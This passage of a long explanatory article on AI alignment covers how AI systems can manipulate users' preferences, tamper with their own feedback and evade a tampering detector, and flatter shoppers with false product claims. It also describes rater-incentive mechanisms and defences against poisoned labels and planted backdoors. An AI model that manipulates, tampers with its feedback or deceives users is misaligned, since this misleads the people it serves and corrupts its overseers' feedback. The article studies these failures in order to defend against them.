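Most people would say that the AI shouldn't convert Bob, but Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can fit a story in which the influence seems welcome. Suppose Bob hates practising the piano and comes to love it once he can play. A teacher who gets him through the first lessons changes his preferences in a way that fits those numbers. A developer can't distinguish the teacher from the conspiracy theorist by the ratings alone, and so has to look at how the influence worked.

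Some cases are easy to judge. The false booking confirmation and the invented statistics won approval only because people didn't know they were false. An assistant that shows a tenant the relevant statute also changes her mind, but it gives her a reason she can check. One-sided advice made up entirely of true statements is harder to judge, and so is Wei Dai's case of an honest assistant that persuades its user of something mistaken. Forbidding all influence would solve the problem, but it would also forbid tutors and therapists, whose purpose is to change people.

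Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences an AI should serve. Every rule either rewarded influence that the person might not want or made the AI too cautious to be much use. The most cautious rule allows the AI to act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no AI. It would permit a tutor the pupil welcomes both before and after the lessons. In Bob's case, the two versions of him disagree, so the rule would not let the AI act.

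### Scoring by earlier preferences

One remedy is to judge the AI by the preferences people held before it influenced them. If Bob's original preferences set the scores, every exposure is worth −100 and the AI leaves him alone.

But earlier preferences aren't always better. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the developer records his preferences, then under the same rule the AI should keep him believing them, and even win him back if he starts to doubt. The rule can also reward influence that a person comes to regret. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there. If a tenant is wrong about the law, her earlier judgement would count against the answer that corrects her.

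Armstrong and colleagues propose a more flexible version, which uses the preferences people would have reported if the AI had never acted. They compare it to telling an agent to pursue whatever goal someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but this gives it no information about what the envelope would otherwise have contained. The method makes any learning process uninfluenceable if the agent follows the instruction properly.

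But nobody can observe what a tenant would have thought without the AI, so the developer has to estimate it. The method also ignores anything the tenant has learned from the AI. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. A developer who wants to keep correcting an assistant after its release, as Christiano's argument about repair requires, therefore has to accept some risk that the assistant will influence the corrections.

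### Decoupled approval

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) keep using people's current judgements but separate each action from the feedback on it. At every step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other, and training uses only that rating.

In an invented example, a supervisor rates helping 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to the rating the system records at that step. The agent currently chooses each action half the time.

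| | Average rating recorded for helping | Average rating recorded for tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 10 |
| Decoupled approval | 6 | 5 |

In ordinary training, tampering raises its own rating. With decoupled approval, half of all ratings receive the extra 10, regardless of which action is being rated. Both averages rise by 5, so helping still has the higher average.

The researchers tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples and could change its recorded feedback by pushing some blocks. A standard agent tampered with its feedback in 78% of episodes, while two agents with decoupled approval did so in 6% and 12%. An agent trained on the true rewards had nothing to gain from moving the blocks but still disturbed them in 6% of episodes. Much of the improvement came from having the agent seek approval one step at a time, since agents that did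 this without decoupling tampered in 18% and 26% of episodes. Penalising the standard agent whenever a detector caught it tampering didn't work, because it learned to move the blocks in ways the detector missed.

The proof behind the method assumes that tampering raises the ratings of all actions equally. The researchers accept that this is often unrealistic, because some actions raise only their own ratings. For example, a persuasive falsehood makes people approve of the answer that contains it. Decoupling also helps little when an assistant's actions are pieces of text. A supervisor can rate pushing a block without anyone pushing it, but has to read an answer to rate it, and reading it may be enough to mislead them.

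The method also assumes that the supervisor can judge an action's long-term effects in advance. In the experiments, a program trained on the true rewards made these judgments. A person would find this much harder, particularly for actions that the agent never carries out.

### Rating after the consequences are known

People could judge answers better if they saw the results first. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used this idea to train shopping assistants. After a simulated customer acted on the advice, a language model simulated the outcome, such as whether a television had the resolution the customer needed. An AI judge saw that outcome before rating the conversation. The simulation can contain mistakes, but it doesn't treat the assistant's claims as evidence, so the assistant can't improve the outcome by exaggerating.

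The researchers then had 200 people shop with help from an assistant trained either in this way or on immediate ratings. Participants rated the assistant after making their decision, and again after those who bought a product had learned whether it met their requirements.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
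| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who looked only at those would have found nothing wrong with the assistant that most buyers regretted trusting. In one example, the assistant claimed two televisions had the required 8K resolution when neither did. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, its first statement about the GPT-4o update, OpenAI similarly blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

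Shopping suits the method because the simulation can look up whether a product meets a requirement. A deposit dispute is harder to simulate because it may last for months and depend on a judge's assessment of the carpet. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations. A developer could wait for real outcomes instead, but would get fewer ratings, and much later.

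Hindsight also corrects mistaken beliefs but doesn't undo changes in preferences. Bob, for example, will look back on his conversion with pleasure. Carroll and colleagues therefore think that judging an AI by people's final preferences gives it an even stronger incentive to influence them than judging it by how they feel at each moment.

Even someone whose preferences haven't changed may never find out that the advice was bad. In the shopping study, participants who bought nothing got no new information before giving their second rating. Similarly, if an assistant wrongly tells a tenant that she has no claim to her deposit, she doesn't pursue it and never discovers that she would have won. A year later, she may still be grateful that the assistant saved her the trouble.

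## Aggregation rules and payments that encourage honest reports

Unlike the grateful tenant, a landlord who lies about which answers are good might report honestly if he gained nothing by lying. The developer can remove that gain by changing how it combines people's reports.

Suppose three housemates want their home at 18, 20 and 25 degrees. If they set the heating to the average of their requests and everyone is honest, they get 21 degrees. But the third housemate can ask for 37, which raises the average to 25. If they use the median (the middle request) instead, honest requests give 20 degrees. The third housemate can't raise this by asking for more than 25, because 20 would still be the middle request, and asking for less than 20 would make the home colder.

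In every strategyproof method, according to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026), other people's reports fix a menu of possible results, and a person who reports honestly gets their favourite item on it. If the other two housemates request 18 and 20 degrees, the median gives the third a menu from 18 to 20, and an honest request gets her 20. The average puts every temperature on her menu, but an honest request gets her only 21.

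### When a median keeps people honest

The median has this property if preferences are single-peaked, a condition the economist Hervé Moulin analysed in 1980. Each person must have one ideal point on a line and like results less as they move away from it in either direction. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, note that the median then also resists manipulation by groups. The housemates who want 18 and 25 could work together to move the median, but one of them would be worse off.

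Even preferences about heating can violate the condition. If the third housemate likes 25 degrees best but prefers 18 over 20 because it costs less, she can ask for 10 and get 18.

The condition is much harder to meet for an assistant's answers, which differ in many ways, including length, tone and legal detail. There is no middle answer among asking for an itemised list, waiting for the landlord and hiring a lawyer. A developer could describe each answer by its features and take the median of the raters' weights for each feature separately, but this can fail if the features come in fixed combinations.

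In an invented example, the assistant can write one of two letters to a landlord. Letter A scores 2 for legal detail and 2 for friendliness, and letter B scores 3 for detail and 0 for friendliness. The developer picks the letter that is worth more under the median weights.

| | Weight on detail | Weight on friendliness | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | 10 | 4 | 28 | 30 |
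| Second rater | 6 | 6 | 24 | 18 |
| Third rater | 15 | 9 | 48 | 45 |
| Medians if everyone is honest | 10 | 6 | 32 | 30 |
| Medians if the first rater claims 20 for detail | 15 | 6 | 42 | 45 |

If everyone is honest, the developer picks A. By exaggerating, the first rater gets the developer to pick B instead, gaining 2 while the other two raters lose a total of 9.

The lie works only because the assistant has to trade detail against friendliness. If it could write a letter with 3 for detail and 2 for friendliness, it would, since all three raters like both. Only the sign of each median would then matter, so the first rater would gain nothing by exaggerating.

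### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues built a training method on this idea and called it the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a rater's choices most probable. The method has four steps:

1. Fit the Bradley-Terry formula to each rater's comparisons separately, which gives an estimate of that rater's weights.
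2. Put a confidence region around each estimate, large enough that it very probably contains the weights the rater is reporting. The region shrinks as the rater gives more ratings. It stays wide for any feature that hardly varied in the comparisons the rater saw.
3. Pick one set of weights from each rater's region and take the median of each weight across the raters. Repeating this for every possible pick gives the full range of possible medians.
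4. Judge each policy by the possible median that is worst for it, and choose the policy that does best on this test.

Suppose the only feature is friendliness, which the policy can set anywhere from −1 (cold) to 1 (warm). The estimated weights of three raters are −0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, each with a margin of 0.4 either way. The median weight could then be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.7. Because it could be negative or positive, either warmth or coldness might be unwelcome, so the method sets friendliness to 0. If more ratings reduce the margin to 0.1, the possible medians run from 0.2 to 0.4, and the method sets friendliness to 1.

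The example also shows why the method is only approximately strategyproof. While the margin is 0.4, the second rater gets nothing from the neutral policy and would get 0.3 from a warm one. If he rates as though his weight were 0.9, the lowest possible median rises to 0.5, and the method selects the warm policy. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that honesty would be every rater's best strategy if the method knew the reported weights exactly, so raters' remaining reason to lie comes from errors in estimating those weights.

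Their first bound limits how much a rater can gain. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

gain from lying ≤ C × √(d/n)

where d is the number of features, n is the number of ratings each rater gives, and C measures how poorly the rater's comparisons cover the things a policy could do. With a hundred times as many ratings, the limit falls to a tenth. A rater can't increase C by lying, because it depends on which outputs the developer shows and not on which ones the rater prefers.

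The other bound limits the loss of social welfare compared with the best possible policy. If k is the number of raters and C′ is a similar measure of coverage, it is roughly

welfare loss ≤ √(d/k) + C′ × k × √(d/n)

The √(d/k) term is the loss from using a median when social welfare depends on the average. The term with k × √(d/n) is the loss from not knowing the weights exactly. Adding raters reduces the first loss but increases the second, unless each rater also gives more ratings.

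Suppose a developer has 40 raters who give 1,000 ratings each, and increases the number of raters to 160. The √(d/k) term halves. But k is now four times as large, so √(d/n) has to fall to a quarter of its value to keep the estimation term level. That requires n to be 16 times as large, or 16,000 ratings per rater, which raises the total from 40,000 to 2.56 million. The number of ratings actually needed may be lower, because the bound is an upper limit. Its factor of k comes from adding up the largest error that each rater's estimate could cause.

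The welfare bound assumes that the median of the raters' weights gets closer to the average as more raters join. This is true if preferences are spread evenly around the average, but not if they are lopsided. In the Pell Grant example, the average benefit is 9.2, but most users lose 1. With many raters, the median therefore stays at −1, and a median rule would leave the information out. The rule resists exaggeration by ignoring how strongly people feel, even when they report it honestly.

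### What the median method assumes

Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that each rater's benefit is a weighted sum of features that the developer already knows. They also assume that the available policies form a hyperrectangle, meaning that the developer can set the average level of each feature anywhere in its range without affecting the others. This second assumption lets the method avoid the 1/k limit on strategyproof methods, because a compromise on every feature is always available.

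The choice between the two letters violates this assumption, and so would many real choices. More legal detail makes an answer longer, and a firmer letter is usually less friendly. A developer could look for features that vary independently, but those features would also have to capture everything the raters care about.

The method also requires a record of who gave each rating. A company could apply it to paid annotators, who may each rate thousands of outputs under one name. It is less suitable for ordinary users, since most leave few ratings and companies often pool them anonymously. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved their results mathematically but didn't test the method on real or simulated raters.

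### Voting on one request at a time

Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid the box by treating each request as a separate choice between two answers. They assume that the developer has already learned every rater's preferences, and that these are again weighted sums of features. For each request, the developer works out which answer each rater would choose and counts that as a vote. This method is strategyproof under any rule in which an extra vote for an answer never makes that answer less likely to be chosen. Exaggerating a preference achieves nothing, because a vote records which answer a rater prefers but not by how much.

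A majority vote on each request satisfies this, and so does following one randomly chosen rater. Wojtowicz and colleagues showed that a single model can give everyone the same average benefit as the random choice, or come as close to it as the developer likes, so the developer doesn't need to train a model for each rater.

They also found that ordinary RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule if each request has only two possible answers, raters choose consistently, and the training requests resemble later ones. This is consistent with the example in which landlords won by burying a rival answer, because that tactic needs at least three answers. A deployed assistant has far more than two possible answers to a request, so the result offers it little protection.

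Following a random rater can lose almost all the possible welfare when a few people care a great deal and the majority mildly disagree. Wojtowicz and colleagues checked how often this happens using real people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. In these data, the rule lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare. But some of the 2,387 people in the chatbot data would still have been worse off under the rule than with a model that chose at random.

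These people had no reason to lie, so the data help measure what is lost by using the rule, but not whether it keeps raters honest. Wojtowicz and colleagues also show how to guarantee everyone a minimum benefit. That would protect the people harmed, but a rater could then gain by exaggerating the harm, as under MaxMin-RLHF.

### Charging people for their influence

Instead of ignoring how strongly people feel, a developer can make them pay for what they claim. The standard way is a VCG charge, named after the economists Vickrey, Clarke and Groves. Each person pays for the loss that their presence causes everyone else:

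charge = (others' total benefit if the developer leaves the person out) − (others' total benefit if the person takes part)

In the earlier example, Ann and Ben share a robot that makes paperclips and staples, and Ben gained by pretending to value only staples. Suppose one unit of benefit is worth one dollar to each of them.

| | Ben is honest | Ben exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| What the robot makes | 90 paperclips | 50 of each |
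| Ben's true benefit | 36 | 50 |
| Ann's benefit if the robot ignores Ben | 90 | 90 |
| Ann's benefit with Ben included | 90 | 50 |
| Ben's charge | 0 | 40 |
| Ben's benefit after the charge | 36 | 10 |

Exaggerating still gets Ben more staples, but he now has to pay the 40 that Ann loses, so he does better by being honest.

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapted these charges to language models. In its scenario, several groups, such as hospitals with different specialities, pay a company to train one model for all of them. Each group reports its size and a reward model that represents its preferences. The company maximises the groups' total benefit minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the charges take that penalty into account.

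Sun and colleagues proved that, with these charges, each group does best by reporting its preferences and size honestly, whatever the others report. Without charges, a group that values every output, but some more than others, can always gain by understating the value of the one it likes least. They also proved that, for common forms of the penalty, any other payment rule with the same guarantee differs only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report. A company could therefore give every group a fixed discount, but it couldn't change how a group's charge depends on that group's own report without losing the guarantee.

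Errors in the reward models weaken the guarantee only slightly. If no score is off by more than ε, a group of w people can gain at most 2wε by misreporting their preferences. For a group of five with errors of up to 0.01, that limit is 0.1.

The main practical difficulty is computing the charges, because the company has to work out what model it would have trained without each group. With ten groups, that takes ten extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest comparing the final model with versions saved during training, which requires no extra training but loses the strict guarantee of honesty. Alternatively, the company could stop each extra run early. This keeps the guarantee, but the company may sometimes have to pay a group instead of charging it.

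They tested the charges on Llama-2 7B, an open model from Meta, with two simulated groups. In one test, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. Without charges, a group gained by overstating its size or its differences with the other group, but with them it did best by reporting honestly in every case tested. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) also uses ideas from auctions to get honest preferences from raters who may be strategic.

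VCG charges suit organisations that already pay for a shared model. They make little sense for a user who presses thumbs-down, since few people would pay to leave a rating. Kleine Buening and colleagues call payments "often impractical", so they looked for a method without them.

### Giving accurate raters more weight

A developer can also reward honest raters by giving them more influence. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024) proposed adjusting each rater's weight according to how accurate their feedback proves, instead of weighting everyone equally. Hao and Duan developed the idea for navigation apps whose users report on traffic.

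In their scheme, each user sees two statements, such as "the road is congested" and "the road is clear", and reports the probability that the first is true. The app trains its language model on a weighted average of these reports, with every user's weight starting at 1. It later checks which statement was true, for example against data from California's network of nearly 40,000 road sensors, and adjusts the weights.

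Whether this encourages honesty depends on how the app measures accuracy. Suppose a user believes there is a 70% chance of congestion, and the penalty is the square of the error. Reporting 70% gives an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Reporting 100% to sound more decisive gives 0.3 × 1² = 0.30. Any other exaggeration also gives a higher average penalty than an honest report. A simple average with fixed weights gives users a reason to exaggerate, as the housemates found. Hao and Duan mention the known "wet bias" of forecasters who may overstate the chance of rain to have more influence on a combined forecast.

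Hao and Duan proved that honest reporting is the best strategy under their scheme, and that the scheme's total error exceeds the most accurate user's by an amount that grows only with √T, where T is the number of rounds. With a hundred times as many rounds, the total excess grows tenfold, so the average excess per round falls to a tenth. With a median, the total excess can grow in proportion to T, because the median never shifts weight toward the most accurate user. In their experiments, they trained language models on real-world datasets.

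The scheme works only if the correct answer eventually becomes known. A sensor can show whether a road was congested, but there is no comparable way to check whether a letter to a landlord was too firm. Developers can partly address this problem with gold questions, whose answers they already know. According to *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), labelling companies often use gold questions to screen workers, weight their labels and decide on bonuses or penalties.

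Gold questions test a rater only on the subjects they cover. A landlord could answer every factual question carefully, build up an excellent record and lie only about matters of judgement. If that record raised his weight from 1 to 3 while nine other raters stayed at 1, he would have a quarter of the influence on those matters instead of a tenth.

Paying for accuracy also becomes more expensive as AI improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* describes a 2025 finding by Bastani and Cachon that workers can rely on AI suggestions that are nearly always right. In an invented example, checking an item carefully takes a worker 50 cents' worth of effort and raises their accuracy from 70% to 95%. A bonus of just over $2 for each correct answer makes the effort worthwhile. If copying an AI already gives 99% accuracy and careful checking gives 99.5%, the bonus has to exceed $100. The OpenAI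 contractors who lost their jobs for using AI faced a similar temptation to rely on it.

### Paying raters for agreeing

When nobody will ever know the right answer, a developer can compare raters with one another, a method called peer prediction. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, designed a version for rankings. Each rater ranks several outputs, earning a point for each pair that they and another rater put in the same order and losing a point for each pair they put in opposite orders.

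Honest reporting earns more if a rater's own opinion is evidence of what others will think. Suppose that one of two answers is better, that both are equally likely beforehand to be the better one, and that each rater independently identifies it 70% of the time. If a rater thinks A is better, the chance that another rater agrees is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. Reporting A therefore earns 0.58 − 0.42 = 0.16 points on average, and reporting B loses 0.16. Clicking without reading earns nothing on average, so the payment also rewards effort.

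Chen and colleagues proved that, in a broad class of models like this one, honesty is a rater's best strategy if the other raters are honest, even if some raters are more reliable than others. Honesty maximizes the rater's average payment and also gives at least as good a chance as any other strategy of reaching any given total. This second property matters to a contractor who only needs a minimum score to keep the job.

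The method works better for questions of quality than for differences of taste or interest. Suppose 80% of raters are tenants who prefer A and 20% are landlords who prefer B. A landlord who honestly reports B loses 0.6 points on average, while one who reports A gains 0.6. The payment gives landlords a reason to hide their preference, and the developer would see more agreement than exists. The proofs exclude this case by assuming that raters always expect others to be more likely to share their preference than not.

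Chen and colleagues tested the method on artificial rankings, where honest reports earned more, as the theory predicts. They also tested it on people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. The real rankings earned more on average than versions the researchers had scrambled, although the scrambled versions were at least as likely to reach some payment totals. The people ranking the sushi weren't offered these payments, so the test can't show how the payments would have changed their answers.

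### What people have tried in practice

Of these approaches, labelling companies widely use only gold questions. The newer methods were tested with simulated raters or existing data. None of these tests gave real people rating an assistant's answers both a private reason to lie and a rule designed to remove that reason.

Such a test matters because people may not respond as the theory predicts. A rater who doesn't understand a median may exaggerate anyway, and one who doesn't trust a payment formula may look for ways around it. Hao and Duan cite research showing that many workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, lied about their background or the devices they owned to get better-paid work. A payment meant to encourage honesty could similarly give raters a new reason to lie.

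### Groups, extra accounts and the wish for influence

The guarantees of honesty mostly cover a single rater acting alone under one name. The methods fail in different ways when that isn't true.

| Method | Raters who coordinate | One person with extra accounts | Someone who values influence above money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of each feature | Can trade support across features | Gains a vote with each account | Can gain little alone, since no money is involved |
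| VCG-style charges | Can cancel each other's charges | Can cancel their own charges | Pays and gets the result |
| Weighting by record | Can share answers to build good records | Can build several good records | Has a reason to be accurate, until a lie is worth more |
| Payment for agreement | Can agree on a shared cue | Earns points when the accounts match | Accepts lower pay |

Participants can manipulate the median by trading support, even when the available policies fill a box. Suppose three companies each gain 3 if an assistant recommends their own product and lose 2 for each rival product it recommends. If they report honestly, each product has one supporter and two opponents, so the assistant recommends none. If two of them agree to support each other, both their products get a majority. Each of the two gains 1, and the third company loses 4. The agreement is fragile, because either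 partner would gain more by secretly opposing the other's product, but it is much safer if one company owns both accounts.

Extra accounts also defeat the simplest median. If the housemate who wants 25 degrees invents two more housemates who agree with her, the requests become 18, 20, 25, 25 and 25, and the median is 25. If a thousand raters split 600 to 400 over whether answers should be friendlier, someone on the losing side would need 201 extra accounts to win. The median limits each account's influence, so it gives much less protection to a developer who can't tell when several accounts belong to the same person.

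VCG charges can fail when two accounts act together. Suppose Ben opens a second account and claims through each that a staple is worth 2 and a paperclip nothing. The robot makes 90 staples. Either account alone would outweigh Ann, so removing one would not change the result, and neither has to pay. Ben gets a true benefit of 54, while Ann's falls from 90 to 0. Two people who both wanted staples could do the same. In the version by Sun and colleagues, two groups could do this by both overstating their size, although neither could gain by doing so alone.

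Raters can exploit payment for agreement by all reporting the same ranking. They then agree on every pair and earn 1 point for each, compared with 0.16 for honest raters in the earlier example. Chen and colleagues suggest showing each rater the answers in a random order and with different wording, which prevents a plan such as "always put the first answer on top". They prove that with these changes, no plan earns more on average than honesty, as long as raters can coordinate only on what they learn about quality.

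But raters can coordinate on something easy to see. Chen and colleagues give the example of people who rank peer reviews by the authors' institutions instead of reading them. Raters of an assistant could all prefer the longer answer, or all ask the same chatbot, and random order wouldn't stop them. Contractors who secretly relied on the same chatbot would earn more than those who judged the answers themselves.

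None of these payments does much to stop someone who mainly wants influence. If a point of agreement is worth ten cents, reporting B instead of A in the earlier example costs a rater about three cents on average. A landlords' association would gladly pay that to change the advice that thousands of tenants receive. VCG charges are larger when a lie does more harm, but a company willing to pay them gets its way whether it has a strong need or is just rich.

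Giving more weight to raters with a record of honest reports encourages honesty in those who want influence, but only while they expect to need that influence later. A fraudster who wants the assistant to recommend a fake law firm this month has no need for later influence, and may have spent the previous month building a good record by correctly answering gold questions (test questions with known answers).

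## Training methods that tolerate or detect false ratings

A developer who can't remove someone's reason to lie can still reduce the harm the lies do. Some training methods limit how much false ratings can affect the outcome of training, some try to find and remove them, and some replace ratings with another source of reward.

### Treating false ratings as exceptions

In ordinary reward-model training, surprising votes have the most influence. A vote's influence on the scores is 1 minus the probability the model assigned to that vote. If the model assigns a 95% probability to a rater preferring answer A over answer B, a vote for B has an influence of 0.95 and a vote for A has 0.05, so one vote for B offsets 19 votes for A.

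Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, developed a method called R3M that weakens surprising votes. It adds a correction, δ, to the Bradley-Terry formula for each comparison:

P(the rater's choice) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(gap + δ)))

Here the gap is the score of the chosen output minus the score of the rejected one. A large δ accounts for a surprising choice as an exception, so the scores don't have to change as much to fit it. Each unit of correction adds a penalty of λ, which keeps most corrections at zero. Training alternates between two steps. It first holds the scores fixed and sets each correction to

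δ = max(ln(1/λ − 1) − gap, 0)

and then adjusts the scores with these corrections in place.

This limits the strength of any vote's pull to λ. If λ is 0.6, the method corrects only choices that the model gave less than a 40% chance. The surprising vote for B then pulls with a strength of 0.6 and balances 12 expected votes instead of 19.

Bukharin and colleagues proved that the error in the scores disappears as data accumulates if the number of false labels grows more slowly than the data, for example from 100 in 10,000 to 1,000 in a million. An attacker who always controls 1% of the ratings violates this condition. The proof also doesn't show that the corrections help, because it uses a penalty so high that any correction would add more to the penalty than it gains in fit. The best correction is therefore zero, and R3M becomes ordinary fitting.

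The experiments are better evidence. The researchers corrupted preferences in several ways and trained three simulated robots on them, and R3M beat ordinary training in 26 of 27 settings. The corruption most like an attack reversed the comparisons with the clearest right answers. When it affected about a quarter of the labels, ordinary training achieved between 8% and 21% of the performance possible with the true reward and R3M achieved between 16% and 26%, so neither method produced a useful robot.

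They also combined R3M with DPO on Llama-2 7B, using two public sets of human preferences. Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, compared each trained model's answers with those of the starting model on 800 prompts per task.

| Training method | Share of dialogues won | Share of summaries won |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 59.9% | 57.7% |
| DPO after filtering the data | 55.1% | 62.6% |
| DPO with R3M | 64.1% | 62.1% |

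R3M gained about 4 points on each task. With 800 prompts, chance could easily move each figure by 3 points, so the gain is modest. R3M also did better than DPO after the researchers reversed some labels at random. But random reversals don't favour any particular answer, and none of the language tests included labels falsified for a purpose.

### Discarding the comparisons that fit worst

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, considered a stronger attacker, who sees the whole data set and can change any share ε of it, including the outputs as well as the preferences. Their general method has three steps:

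1. Fit the scores while leaving out the share ε of comparisons that fit worst. The computer keeps the comparisons that the current scores make most probable, refits the scores, and repeats until the fit stops improving.
2. Put a confidence region around the fitted scores, wide enough to allow for the damage the attacker could have done.
3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable scores in that region.

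In the earlier example, 73 of 100 raters honestly preferred answer A. If an attacker switches ten of those votes to B, the result is 63 to 37. If the developer then discards the ten votes that fit worst, all ten come from B's side, and A's share rises to 63 of 90, or 70%, close to the honest 73%.

But if the attacker changes 24 votes, B leads by 51 to 49. Discarding the 24 votes that fit worst now removes votes for A, and B's share rises to 67%. In this simple case, trimming helps only while the honest side is ahead. Comparisons on related questions might still reveal the false votes, if the attacker hasn't changed those too. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026), which extends the same kind of attack to several agents, requires ε to be less than one half.

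Mandal and colleagues proved limits on how much worse the resulting policy can be than the best one. If the data varies enough in every feature that matters, the limit is roughly proportional to ε, the share of ratings that are false. Under weaker assumptions, it grows with the square root or the fourth root of ε. Cutting the false share from 4% to 1% reduces the limit to about a quarter if it is proportional to ε, half if it grows with the square root, and 71% if it grows with the fourth root.

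These results assume that an output's value is a weighted sum of known features. The researchers' only experiment was a preliminary simulation in a grid world, and they describe tests on language models as future work.

### Removing the comparisons that could do most damage

Yang, Xu and Lai turned their earlier analysis of attacks on DPO into a defence in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026). The developer has no clean data and doesn't know who lied, but supplies K, an upper limit on the number of reversed labels.

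In a simplified model of DPO, reversing a label shifts the training by an amount that depends on how different the two outputs are, not on which one the rater preferred. The developer can therefore rank every comparison by the damage a false label would do, without guessing which labels are false. Trim-K deletes the K most dangerous comparisons, while Soft-Trim-K keeps them but gives them less weight. In the main experiment, K was 48,000. Soft-Trim-K gave the most dangerous comparison a weight of 0.09, the 24,000th a weight of 0.30, and the 48,000th almost full weight.

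That experiment used 160,000 comparisons from Reddit. Yang and colleagues reversed 30% of them, far more than the few per cent in most studies of attacks, and called this a severe stress test. They then measured how far each policy was from the one clean data would have produced, where 0 means no difference.

| What happened to the labels | DPO | Trim-K | Soft-Trim-K |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker reversed the 48,000 most dangerous | 0.155 | 0.018 | 0.064 |
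| The researchers reversed 48,000 at random | 0.041 | 0.039 | 0.037 |
| Nobody reversed any, but the developer set K to 48,000 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.007 |

Trim-K gets its best result because the attacker reversed exactly the comparisons that Trim-K deletes. The remaining 0.018 comes from losing that data, as the last row shows.

Another attack chose its false labels to steer the model towards a particular policy. Trimming alone didn't help, and by one measure it left the model slightly further from the clean result than ordinary DPO did. Yang and colleagues had to add a second penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which let Trim-K reduce the damage by 9%, from 0.130 to 0.118. The same penalty made the results worse when labels were reversed at random, leaving the model about 0.09 from the clean result, more than double the distance for undefended DPO.

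In further tests on three data sets, the defences with the added penalty did better than DPO when an attacker controlled 20% to 30% of the labels. With fewer false labels, the defences could distort the result more than the attack did, and a realistic attacker probably controls much less than 20%. The policies in the main experiment also only assigned probabilities to existing answers, using 384 numerical features of the text, and did not generate new ones.

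A round of training on trusted ratings can also limit damage. Sanderson and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in three stages: imitation of examples, DPO, then RLHF. They poisoned the data for the first and last stages but not the DPO data. The clean DPO stage largely suppressed the backdoor from the first stage, and the false comparisons in the last stage did not revive it. A backdoor that they planted in the DPO data itself did persist. A developer with few carefully checked ratings might therefore do well to use them between two less trusted stages.

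### Scores that reveal disagreement

A standard reward model can give the same score to an answer that everyone finds mediocre and an answer that half the raters love and half hate. Siththaranjan and colleagues designed distributional preference learning to tell these apart. Instead of a single score, each output gets a spread of scores. In one version, the spread has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

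P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. Suppose A's mean is 1 point higher than B's. If σ is 0.5 for both answers, the model predicts that 92% of raters will prefer A. If σ is 2 for both, it predicts 64%. The spread represents differences between raters, so it doesn't disappear as the developer collects more ratings.

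The researchers tested this on a public data set from Anthropic. Raters had chosen the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half, but the researchers didn't label which was which for the model. The outputs explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model learned only from the helpfulness ratings, and 77% when it learned only from the harmlessness ratings. The figure fell to 53% when the model learned from both, so the method had detected that the raters were applying different standards. A developer could look for a landlords' campaign similarly, by checking which subjects have an unusually wide spread of scores.

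Siththaranjan and colleagues also used the spread to make a reward model more cautious, judging each answer by its 1st percentile score instead of its average. They tried this on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Spread of scores, judged by the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
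| Spread of scores, judged by the 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning the spread improved results only when the researchers used it cautiously. The results date from 2023 and cover the jailbreaks of that time. The researchers compared ready-made answers and didn't train an assistant on the scores, and none of the ratings were deliberately false.

The same caution could help an attacker who submits false ratings. Suppose 98% of raters value an answer at 5 and the other 2% claim to value it at −5. The answer's average is 4.8, but its 1st percentile is −5, so the cautious reward model ranks it below a bland answer that everyone values at 1. A group of 2% can veto an answer this way whether or not its members are sincere. The method also fails to detect false ratings if the only people rating answers about houseboats are dishonest and agree with one another.

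### Filters, account limits and rewriting

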